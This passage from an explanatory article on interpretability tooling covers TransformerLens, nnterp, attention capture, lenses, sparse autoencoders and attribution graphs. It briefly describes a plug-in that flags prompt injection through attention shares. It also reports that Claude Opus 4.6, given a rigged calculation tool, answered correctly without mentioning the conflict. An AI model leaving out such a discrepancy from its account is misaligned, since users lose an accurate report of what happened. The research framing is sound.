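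| Change | What looks different |
|---|---|
| Folding LayerNorm | The normalised vector that enters each attention layer, MLP and the unembedding |
| Centring the writing matrices | The residual stream and everything added to it |
| Centring the unembedding | The logits, though not the probabilities |
| Moving the value biases | The value vectors and the output of each head |

The changes are most useful for direct logit attribution, which measures how far one component's output raises the score of a particular word. The researcher takes the dot product of the component's output and the word's column of the unembedding matrix. Suppose that column is $(1, 1)$ and a head writes $(1, -1)$ to the stream. The product is 0, so the head looks irrelevant. But the final LayerNorm multiplies the stream by $g$ first. If $g = (2, 0.5)$, the folded column is $(2, 0.5)$ and the product is 1.5 (before the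 division, which rescales every component equally). TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* warns that without folding, these results will be misleading and may be incorrect. Centring the unembedding also helps. A head that adds 2 to every logit has no effect on the prediction, but it appears to favour "Paris" by 2. After centring, its score is 0.

Other methods need the original weights. Tuned Lens, a tool that converts intermediate layers into predictions, applies the final LayerNorm itself, so its tutorial switches folding off to avoid applying $g$ twice. Probes and steering vectors trained on a model's original activations also need the original residual stream, because centring shifts every vector in it.

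The result of even a simple ablation can depend on the setting. Nanda's experiment, described earlier, set a head's value vectors to zero. The old defaults moved the head's constant contribution into the layer's bias, so the ablation left it in place. With the original weights, the same line of code also removes the constant, so the loss may differ.

### TransformerLens 3 wraps the original model

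Bryce Meyer, the maintainer before Larson, asked for $10,000 on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, to spend two months building a replacement for the rewritten models. Nanda encouraged the application and funded those two months. The replacement, `TransformerBridge`, came out on 17 April 2026 in TransformerLens 3.0.

The bridge keeps Hugging Face's code and puts hook points around its parts. For each architecture, someone writes an adapter, a Python class with three elements:

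- settings, such as whether the model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm
- a map from TransformerLens names to the model's own names, like the table at the start of this section
- rules for rearranging weights, for example to split GPT-2's combined matrix into queries, keys and values

One adapter works for every model with the same architecture, so 48 adapters covered about 9,000 models at launch, compared with about 200 models in version 2. Researchers can also write an adapter for a private model and register it from their own code, according to TransformerLens's *External Architecture Adapter Registration*.

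The bridge loads the weights unchanged. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` applies the old folding and centring, which TransformerLens recommends for code that relies on them. The migration is easy to get wrong because an old notebook can run without that call. Its hook names still work and its arrays have the same shapes, but the residual stream is no longer centred and the unembedding no longer includes the final $g$.

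At launch, the bridge had no replacement for the old options to spread a model over several GPUs or load only its first few layers. Larson described support for Mamba, an architecture without attention, as a rough proof of concept. By September 2026, the developers had added dozens more adapters, many written with Anthropic's model Claude, and support for loading a model across several GPUs, according to a copy of the project's code repository from that month, TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*. The old `HookedTransformer` still works in version 3, but the maintainers plan to remove it in the next major version.

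### How closely does the bridge match?

Tests compare every new adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face model, and for many adapters the logits match exactly. But as of 7 July 2026, the developers had verified only 1,109 of the 15,585 models on the library's supported list, or about 7 per cent. They ran that round of tests on ordinary processors, which limited them to models of up to about 10 billion weights. For several families of larger models, they had tested only a miniature version with random weights.

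Tests on a miniature model can miss an error. Arcee's Trinity models normalise the output of each attention layer and MLP before adding it to the stream, which makes folding unsafe. The miniature passed every test, probably because normalisation weights usually start at 1 before training, so folding them changes nothing. When the developers tried a real 6-billion-weight model in compatibility mode, its loss was 10.87 instead of 2.34, meaning the typical probability of the right token fell from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 53,000. They disabled folding for the architecture.

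The bridge also does some of the computation itself. Attention patterns and similar values don't always pass between modules, so several adapters recompute attention in the library's own code, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* explains for one type of model. This brings back, on a smaller scale, the risk that the notebook's numbers differ from the real model's. While adding Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the developers found that this code assumed Llama's way of encoding position, which made some logits wrong by as much as 13.6. Another adapter exposed a bug that left the wrappers in training mode, so models with dropout (a training technique that randomly sets some values to zero) could give a different answer each time they ran the same prompt.

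The developers found these errors by comparing numbers, which is a stronger check than comparing shapes. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the expected shape at every hook point, and a test checks the shapes on several models. But the page gives `attn.hook_out` as the new name for two different arrays, the attention layer's output and the residual stream after that output is added to it. Both have one vector per token and the same width, so a shape test would accept either.

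In GPT-2, a researcher can check whether the array is the attention output by adding it to the transformer layer's input and the MLP's output. If it is, the sum will equal the transformer layer's output.

### nnterp gives NNsight common names

Clément Dumas's library, nnterp, starts from NNsight and adds the uniform names that it lacks. It uses NNsight's renaming feature to give every model names close to Llama's, so `transformer.h` in GPT-2 becomes `layers`. The original names continue to work. A notebook can then switch models by changing one string:

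```python
model = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2")
with model.trace("The truth is the"):
    stream = model.layers_output[5].save()
```

`layers_output` is an accessor, a property that finds the right array whatever format the model's code returns. Similar accessors exist for the inputs and outputs of attention layers and MLPs, and researchers can read them or assign to them. Dumas reports that the interface works for more than 50 model variants. (The number of architecture families is given as 16 in the paper's abstract and 21 in its main text.) For an unfamiliar architecture, the researcher supplies the names in a short configuration.

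When nnterp loads a model, it runs four checks:

- The outputs of the modules have the expected shapes.
- Attention probabilities sum to 1, if the user has enabled access to them.
- Interventions change the model's output.
- Skipping a layer preserves causality, a test the paper doesn't describe further.

Dumas calls these sanity checks and warns that subtle errors may go undetected. For example, if a custom configuration swapped the names of attention and the MLP, the shapes would still be right.

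nnterp's common interface is also coarser than TransformerLens's. The package page for version 1.3.0, *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers*, still lists queries, keys and values among the features to add. A researcher who needs them has to use NNsight and the model's own names.

### The update that changed what a layer returns

A notebook that wraps the original model code avoids copying errors, but it can break when that code changes. Llama and Qwen layers, for example, changed in the same way as the GPT-2 layer described earlier. Starting with version 4.54 of Transformers, they returned the residual stream itself instead of a tuple, so `output[0]` no longer selected the whole stream.

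Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the last token's vector matters at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The batch has 32 prompts of 15 tokens each, and the stream is 4,096 numbers wide:

```python
with lm.trace(prompts):
    lm.model.layers[10].output[0][:, -1] = 0
    logits = lm.output.logits.save()
```

| | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| `output` | a tuple containing the stream | the stream, 32 × 15 × 4,096 |
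| `output[0]` | the stream, 32 × 15 × 4,096 | the first prompt, 15 × 4,096 |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | the last token of every prompt, 32 × 4,096 | the last number in each token's vector, 15 values |

Under the old version, the code erases the last token's vector in all 32 prompts. Under the new one, it sets 15 numbers to zero in the first prompt and leaves the other 31 prompts alone. No error message appears, the model's answers hardly change, and the researcher concludes that the vector doesn't matter.

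Other mistakes of this kind would have been easier to spot. For example, writing a saved vector of 4,096 numbers into those 15 places stops the program because the sizes don't match. But adding a steering vector to `output[0]` causes no error and affects only the first prompt, so a quick test on one prompt would have missed the mistake.

Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but gives no count or examples. nnterp's checks caught the change on the day of the release. Its accessors now handle both formats, so `model.layers_output[10][:, -1] = 0` sets layer 10's output to zero at the last token of every prompt under either version.

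## How are attention patterns captured and shown?

A library like nnterp can give attention layers the same names across models, but that doesn't guarantee access to the attention pattern. Ordinary model code holds the pattern only briefly inside the layer, and the fastest code never stores it.

### From queries and keys to a table

A head scores each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query and the other's key. With the queries as the rows of a matrix $Q$ and the keys as the rows of $K$, each $d$ numbers long, the whole pattern is

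$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)$$

Vectors with more entries tend to have larger dot products, so the model divides by $\sqrt{d}$ to compensate. In GPT-2 small, $d$ is 64, so it divides by 8. $M$ is the causal mask, which is 0 on and below the diagonal and $-\infty$ above it, so later tokens get a weight of zero. The softmax then turns each row into weights that sum to 1.

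Take the three tokens "Aunt Sally Aunt" and a head with $d = 4$. The numbers are invented:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&2&2\\2&2&0&0\\0&0&2&2\end{pmatrix},\quad K = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&1\\1&1&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{4}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\1&0&2\\1&2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The mask removes the last two scores from the first row and the last score from the second. In the third row, softmax exponentiates 1, 2 and 0 to get 2.718, 7.389 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 11.107. The finished pattern is:

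| | Weight on "Aunt" | Weight on "Sally" | Weight on second "Aunt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sally" | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| second "Aunt" | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |

The second "Aunt" draws mainly on "Sally", the word that followed the first "Aunt". Researchers call this attending to "Sally". The first "Aunt" has the same query, so without the mask it would also attend mainly to "Sally", the word the model is supposed to predict there.

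### What the tables cost

A large model's patterns take up far more space than those of GPT-2 small. Take a model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, and give it a prompt of 8,192 tokens. At two bytes per number, the sizes are:

| Stored values | Size |
|---|---|
| Every attention pattern | 687 GB |
| The patterns of one layer | 8.6 GB |
| The pattern of one head | 134 MB |
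| One row of that pattern | 16 KB |
| The residual stream after every layer | 11 GB |

A researcher could save the whole residual stream on one large GPU, but saving the attention patterns would take several GPUs. Even a model that discards each layer's patterns before computing the next needs 8.6 GB of memory for them.

### Why fast code never stores the table

Moving all those numbers also takes time. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) point out in *FlashAttention* that standard attention code writes the scores to the GPU's main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the weights, and reads those back to multiply them by the values. An Nvidia A100 can move 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second to and from its main memory. The small memories next to its 108 processing units are about ten times faster but together hold only about 21 MB, less than a sixth of the one-head pattern above.

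FlashAttention therefore works through the table in blocks that fit in the fast memory. Calculating any final softmax weight requires the sum of the whole row, so the method keeps a running maximum and sum for each row and rescales earlier results as new blocks arrive.

In the third row of the example, suppose the first block covers "Aunt" and "Sally", with scores of 1 and 2. Subtracting the maximum before exponentiating gives 0.368 and 1, which add up to 1.368, so the provisional weights are 0.269 and 0.731. The program mixes the two value vectors in those proportions and discards the weights. The second block adds a score of 0, which contributes 0.135 and raises the sum to 1.503. The program multiplies the earlier mixture by 1.368/1.503, or 0.910, and adds the last value vector with a weight of 0.090. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as with the full table, but the program never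 computes the final weight of 0.665 on "Sally".

In a test on GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens, Dao and colleagues cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and attention time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, counting the forward pass and the gradients. Their method did slightly more arithmetic than the standard code. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, the method's second version divided the work better across the GPU, and the third added low-precision computation.

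PyTorch treats the faster, fused computation as a single operation that takes in queries, keys and values and returns the mixed values. An interpretability tool's hook can access these inputs and outputs, but there is no table of attention weights in between for it to read or change.

### Slower code or a second calculation

One solution is to run the model with its older attention code, usually called eager attention, which computes the table step by step. In nnterp, the researcher asks for this when loading the model:

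```python
model = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2", enable_attention_probs=True)
with model.trace(prompt):
    pattern = model.attention_probabilities[5].save()
```

nnterp reaches the table through NNsight's `.source` feature, which identifies operations by their names in the model's code. To support a new architecture, someone has to read through that code, find where it computes the weights, and write a short function that points there. Dumas warns that a new Hugging Face release can break this access just by renaming the variable. When he wrote the paper, attention access was still unfinished for four model classes, including the one for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models.

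A missing name at least produces an error. If the function points to the wrong array, nnterp's check that each row sums to 1 would catch raw scores from before the softmax, but not heads in the wrong order, because every head's rows sum to 1 in any order.

The other solution leaves the fast code in place and saves the queries and keys, so the researcher can compute the pattern later. In the large model above, each query and each key is 128 numbers long. For one head and 8,192 tokens, the queries and keys take up about 4 MB, while the pattern takes up 134 MB. The saving shrinks as prompts get shorter, and below 256 tokens the pattern is smaller than the queries and keys.

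*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in for the inference engine vLLM that uses this method. Its example configuration lists 41 heads in IBM's Granite 3.1 8B and keeps only the last token's query, which is enough to compute the last row of each pattern. From these rows, the plug-in calculates the share of attention that goes to the developer's instructions rather than the user's text. A low share may mean that the text contains a prompt injection, an attempt to override the instructions.

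The second calculation has to match the model's own. Many recent models rotate queries and keys according to their position, so vectors saved before the rotation give a plausible but wrong pattern. A researcher can check by multiplying the recomputed pattern by the head's values and comparing the result with what the model's attention code returned. This method works only for reading patterns. To change a pattern during the run, the researcher must either use the eager code or alter the queries and keys before the fast code receives them.

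### How notebook displays work

Once the table of attention weights is in the notebook, a display library writes it into a web page along with the tokens, and the browser shows the page under the cell. Because the interactive part runs in the browser, pointing at another token updates the picture without running the model again, but the page has to contain every weight on display. GPT-2 small's patterns for a 1,000-token prompt would take up nearly 900 MB of text at six characters per weight, so researchers usually display a few heads or a short prompt.

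BertViz has three views, which *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) demonstrates on GPT-2 and on BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. The attention-head view prints the tokens in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Colours identify the heads, and heavier lines mean larger weights. In an example from *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), nearly all the lines for one GPT-2 head slope up one step, from a token to the one before it. The model view shows a thumbnail for every head in every layer, and the neuron view shows the individual query and key numbers used to compute an attention weight.

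CircuitsVis, which many TransformerLens users rely on, draws each head's attention pattern as a grid of coloured squares. The researcher picks a head from a row of thumbnails, then points at a token in the text to highlight the tokens it attends to. Its forerunner was *PySvelte*, a library for connecting Python to JavaScript displays, which Anthropic released as an unsupported example and archived in December 2021. TransformerLens's demonstration notebook installs CircuitsVis and mentions PySvelte only as a backup.

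Treescope, from Google DeepMind, displays arrays of any kind. It colours each number and arranges extra dimensions as a grid of smaller tables, so the attention patterns of one GPT-2 layer appear as 12 squares. This makes it easy to check an array's shape or spot an odd value, but a plain array doesn't include the tokens, so the researcher has to match them to the rows and columns.

All these displays show one prompt at a time, and a head may behave differently on other text. *AttentionViz* (2023) describes a tool that plots a head's queries and keys from many inputs as points in a shared space, where a query generally lies near the keys it matches. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Anthropic that starts with a scatter plot of all the model's heads, arranged by measures the researcher chooses. Selecting a head brings up passages from a large dataset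 where that head was most active. Each token's colour shows its largest attention weight, and pointing at the token shows where that weight goes.

Using HeadVis, researchers found one attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does three unrelated jobs. It links the two parts of a year (the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776"), the pieces of a long word, and successive line breaks. Earlier work had identified only the line-break job. Even many examples on screen could fail to reveal part of the rule for years. When the researchers tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

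Few of these tools get long-term support. Anthropic describes the code in its *headvis* repository as an unmaintained reference implementation. As of March 2025, CircuitsVis had last changed in December 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

### A pattern that a person can recognise

The second "Aunt" in the worked example attends as tokens do in an induction head, one of the best-understood types of attention head. When a token has appeared before, an induction head attends to whatever came after it last time and raises the probability of that token coming next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that this takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the one after it, so the vector for "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came before. The second, the induction head itself,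 can then match the query from the later "Aunt" with the key from "Sally".

To find induction heads, researchers use a sequence of random tokens repeated once, so that the model can't rely on knowing which words ordinarily go together. If the sequence has 50 tokens, the prompt has 100. In a heatmap with attending tokens as rows, an induction head produces a bright diagonal stripe in the lower half. Token 60 is the same as token 10, so the bright square in row 60 is in column 11, and the stripe runs 49 columns to the left of the main diagonal. In the upper half, before the repeat, most of the weight usually falls in the first column. A head that attends to earlier copies of the same token produces almost the same picture, with the stripe one column further left, so checking the column numbers helps tell the two apart.

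The stripe shows where the head's information comes from. To confirm that this is an induction head, the researcher also has to check that its output raises the score of the correct next token.

Attention patterns on ordinary text are harder to interpret. Luger and colleagues measure an induction score, the average weight that a head gives to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. The score works well for heads that match identical tokens, but some heads in later layers match by meaning or sound. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The induction score doesn't count this because "gleam" has not appeared before, and a person looking at the pattern would have to notice the rhyme.

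### Long prompts

At 100,000 tokens, one head's attention pattern takes up 20 GB. On a screen 2,000 pixels wide, each pixel would have to represent a block of 50 by 50 weights, so averaging would hide a single strong weight. The head's saved queries and keys would take up about 51 MB, and a tool could use them to compute the rows for a few chosen tokens without building the full pattern.

Showing only the largest weights also makes a display easier to read, but it can hide a connection made by a single head if the tool averages the heads first. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) draws the flow of information between layers as bands of varying width. The paper reports that attention often made the diagram hard to read, so users can limit it to the strongest connections. The diagram uses the average over all the heads in a layer. If one head out of 32 puts a weight of 0.96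 on a token and the others put no weight on it, the average is 0.03, and the connection may disappear.

Luger and colleagues say that heads that often attend over long distances have been studied less than others. They suggest using HeadVis on long transcripts, for instance to see how a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) influences an assistant throughout a conversation.

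### Does a pattern explain the output?

A large attention weight may not be a reason for the model's answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks, which process text in sequence, with a single attention layer on top. In one example, a model judged a film review to be negative and put much of its attention on the word "waste". A very different set of weights, concentrated on words such as "was", gave the same prediction. They also compared the attention weights with how sensitive the prediction was to each word. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking, the average agreement was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for sorting newsgroup posts.

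Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of attention with sensitivity but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation among several. Attention hardly mattered on some of the tasks. For example, making all the weights equal lowered the score for sorting news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960.

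They then gave the original weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. On a task of identifying diabetes from hospital records, the model scored 0.753 with these weights, compared with 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights trained to differ from the originals. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered. On a similar task about anaemia, however, the alternative weights did just as well.

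Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and compared the effect with that of removing a random weight. Removing the largest weight nearly always had more effect. But for their main type of model, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance, which also fits the other two papers' results.

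The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate as unlikely to end soon. Part of it is about what people want from an explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which input words mattered should use methods designed to measure that. Interpretability researchers more often want to know what a particular head does, and the pattern is direct evidence of where that head gets its information. The experiments on recurrent networks also apply only partly to a model such as GPT-2, which has 144 patterns instead of one. As in recurrent networks, though, a large weight on a word may have little to do with the word itself, because after the first layer the vector at each position already contains information from other tokens.

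An attention pattern also doesn't show the length of the vectors that the head moves. In the worked example, "Sally" has an attention weight of 0.731 on "Aunt" and 0.269 on itself. If the vector that the head would add for "Aunt" has length 0.1 and the one for "Sally" has length 1, the contributions are 0.073 and 0.269, and the order reverses. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose measuring this product of weight and length instead of the weight alone. In BERT, they found that heads often put large weights on the marker that separates two passages, but the vectors there were so short that the marker contributed little. Such a head does almost nothing, though the marker would look important in a heatmap of its weights. The correction takes little computation and is worth making, but length is still only a rough measure, since a long vector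 may point in a direction that later layers don't use.

Finding out why a head attends to a token takes further experiments. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". They took the heads that carried the name forward, between 3 and 10 per cent of the total, and removed from their keys the information that "Sally" was the name of an aunt or uncle. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They probably needed to change so many heads because others compensated. When they held the remaining attention patterns fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough. So even if removing one head's attention doesn't change the output, that head may have contributed to it.

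In one of Luger and colleagues' examples, an attention head has a weight of 0.87 from the word "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The passage is about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. The head seems to respond to a country that doesn't fit the passage, but a viewer couldn't learn that from the two words the pattern links.

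## How do tools turn activations into something a person can read?

Each row and column of an attention pattern is labeled with a token, but the numbers in a residual stream vector have no labels or obvious meanings. Researchers have several ways to turn such a vector into words. The simplest is to apply the model's own output step to the vector, and the most elaborate is to train a second language model to describe it.

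### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the model's last two steps, normalisation and multiplication by the unembedding matrix, and applies them to a middle layer. With vectors written as columns, the readout for the stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

In NNsight this takes a few lines:

```python
with lm.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
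    stream = lm.transformer.h[5].output
    logits = lm.lm_head(lm.transformer.ln_f(stream))
    top = logits[0, -1].topk(5).indices.save()
print(lm.tokenizer.decode(top))
```

The code takes GPT-2's residual stream after the sixth layer and prints the five highest-scoring tokens at the end of the prompt. If a layer returns a tuple, the second line needs `output[0]`. Repeating this for every layer shows roughly how the prediction develops.

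The lens always returns a ranking of tokens, even when the vector is in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode. It assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. This is reasonable near the end of the model, where few layers remain to change the vector, but less so in early layers. If "Paris" first appears near the top after the ninth layer, the model may have computed the city there, or it may have computed it earlier and stored it in a different form.

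### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction for this. Their Jacobian lens, developed at Anthropic, adds one matrix per layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

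A Jacobian records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. Here it relates the stream at token $t$ in layer $\ell$ to the final stream at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The researchers averaged it over token positions and a thousand prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer. For GPT-2 small, each matrix would have 768 × 768 entries. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

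Suppose a stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding matrix scores "tea" by the first and "coffee" by the second. For $h = (1, 0)$, the logit lens returns "tea". But suppose the later layers, on average, add three times the first number to the second. Then

$$J h = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

and the Jacobian lens returns "coffee", the word that this activation tends to make the model produce. The averaging is there to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from what the model does with it in one prompt.

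Computing the matrices requires many backward passes, but a readout afterwards takes little more compute than the logit lens. Researchers can use Anthropic's library to load ready-made matrices for some open models from Hugging Face.

Most of the paper's experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout changed from "arithmetic" in the earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. Neither number appeared in the output. In the final layers, the readout changed to the next piece of the word being copied.

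To check that such words affect the model's answer, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the stream's component along the "Soccer" vector with an equal one along the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

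Some effect was guaranteed, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on output words. For a harder test, the researchers obtained concept vectors without the lens, by recording the stream after prompts such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracting an average. They then split each vector into a part that a few lens vectors could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, against 5 per cent for the remainder at the same strength. So the lens seems to find the part of an activation that the model can report.

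A short list of lens vectors never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations, so a concept's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model isn't using it. The lens also works one token at a time, which is awkward for concepts that take several tokens to name, and its readouts in roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. The tuned lens, an older method, trains a map for each layer to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tended to skip ahead to the answer, which hides intermediate steps like the "nine" above.

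Within months, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published a revision in *Circuits Updates*, having found that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and learns a weight for each, mostly discarding the bad groups. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original in existing code. They report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably, though they describe the work as closer to a lab-meeting update than a finished paper.

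### Looking up a feature

Both lenses can describe an activation only in words from the model's vocabulary. Sparse autoencoders learn their own list of features from data. SAELens, an open-source library, downloads autoencoders that other people have trained:

```python
place = "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre"
sae = SAE.from_pretrained("gpt2-small-res-jb", place)
features = sae.encode(cache[place])
```

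The first argument to `from_pretrained` names a published collection and the second a place in the model. In the basic design, an autoencoder computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $x$ is the activation, $f$ the list of features and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For this collection, `features` contains 24,576 numbers per token, nearly all of them zero. Each feature has its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

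An autoencoder needs activations of the kind it was trained on. Activations from the wrong layer of the same model have the right shape but produce meaningless features. Less obviously, activations from the right layer can also produce meaningless features if the model's weights were processed differently. For example, an autoencoder trained on centred activations needs centred ones, which TransformerLens 3 no longer supplies by default.

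The code returns feature numbers without names. A researcher can look up what feature 7,000 responds to on Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature of many autoencoders. The page shows the passages where the feature was most active, with each token shaded by how strongly the feature responds to it, and usually a short label written by a language model. It also lists the output words that the feature promotes or suppresses, and gives its density, which is the share of tokens on which it is active. Users can search for features by description or by entering their own text, and can steer the model with a feature and compare the result with its normal output. A notebook can fetch the same data through an API, so a researcher can get the labels for many features without opening each page.

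The top examples are the part of the page that readers can most easily over-interpret. A feature with a density of 0.1 per cent is active on about 1,000 tokens in a million. If the page shows the strongest 20, the reader sees 2 per cent of the cases, and the other 98 per cent may look quite different. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection. Readers can check an interpretation by looking at examples from the middle of the activation range, and by testing a few sentences that should activate the feature and a few that shouldn't.

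Steering tests whether a feature affects the output, but many features that respond cleanly to a concept have little effect when amplified. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, link how well a feature steers the model to its connections with later parts of the model. A page of the feature's top examples doesn't show those connections.

Autoencoders also leave out part of the activation, so a list of ten active features can omit something the model needs. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is two years old, but autoencoders still have this problem.

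Researchers also disagree about whether the extra dictionary is necessary. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that most neurons in large models are readable as they are. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Some researchers saw this as a breakthrough, while others thought it solid but overstated. If it holds up, a tool could show pages for the neurons themselves and avoid the dictionary's reconstruction error.

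### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky and Chlenski, 2024) explains that an autoencoder feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so tracing a feature back through an MLP quickly becomes unmanageable. A transcoder, which is a sparse network trained to imitate the MLP itself, avoids this problem by using a few active features to predict the MLP's output from its input.

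*Circuit Tracing* (2025), from Anthropic, uses a version called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of later MLPs as well as the one they imitate. Swapping the transcoders in for the MLPs produces a replacement model, and the method traces the computation there. In May 2025 a group that included members of Anthropic's fellows programme released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that does this for small open models, with a tutorial notebook. The main calls are short:

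```python
model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
graph = attribute("The capital of the state containing Dallas is", model)
```

The second line returns an attribution graph for this prompt, which Neuronpedia can display. Most of its nodes are features active at a particular token and layer. The others are the input tokens, the most likely output tokens and error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoders did not reproduce. Each edge represents the direct contribution of one node to another. To make the contributions add up, the method fixes the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their values for this prompt.

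Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for Texas has a total input of 6, ignoring its bias. An attribution graph might trace 4 of that to a feature for Dallas, 1.5 to a feature for "state" and 0.5 to an error node. An edge from the Texas feature to the output "Austin" would suggest that the model answers in two steps, first finding the state and then its capital.

The error nodes show where the graph has gaps but don't explain them. They have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there. A researcher should check how much of the influence on the answer comes from error nodes before interpreting the rest of the graph, and circuit-tracer can calculate this. The graph also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it shows what moved between two tokens but not why a head attended from one to the other. The full graph may have thousands of nodes, so readers usually see a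 pruned version, and dropping the weak nodes can hide an effect that many of them produce together.

So a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers can test it by intervening on that model. In the Dallas example, they would suppress the Texas feature and check whether "Austin" becomes less likely. A more demanding test replaces the Texas feature with a California feature, which should make the model output "Sacramento" if the two-step account is right. If the model still outputs "Austin", it may have another route to the answer, or the transcoder may have introduced a step that the real MLPs don't perform.

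*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) includes a graph from a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph shows that it had worked out the sum itself and largely ignored the tool. An "ends in 91" feature was already active while the model processed the question, before it called the tool. An "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's result but contributed less to the final answer.

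### Asking a model to read the activation

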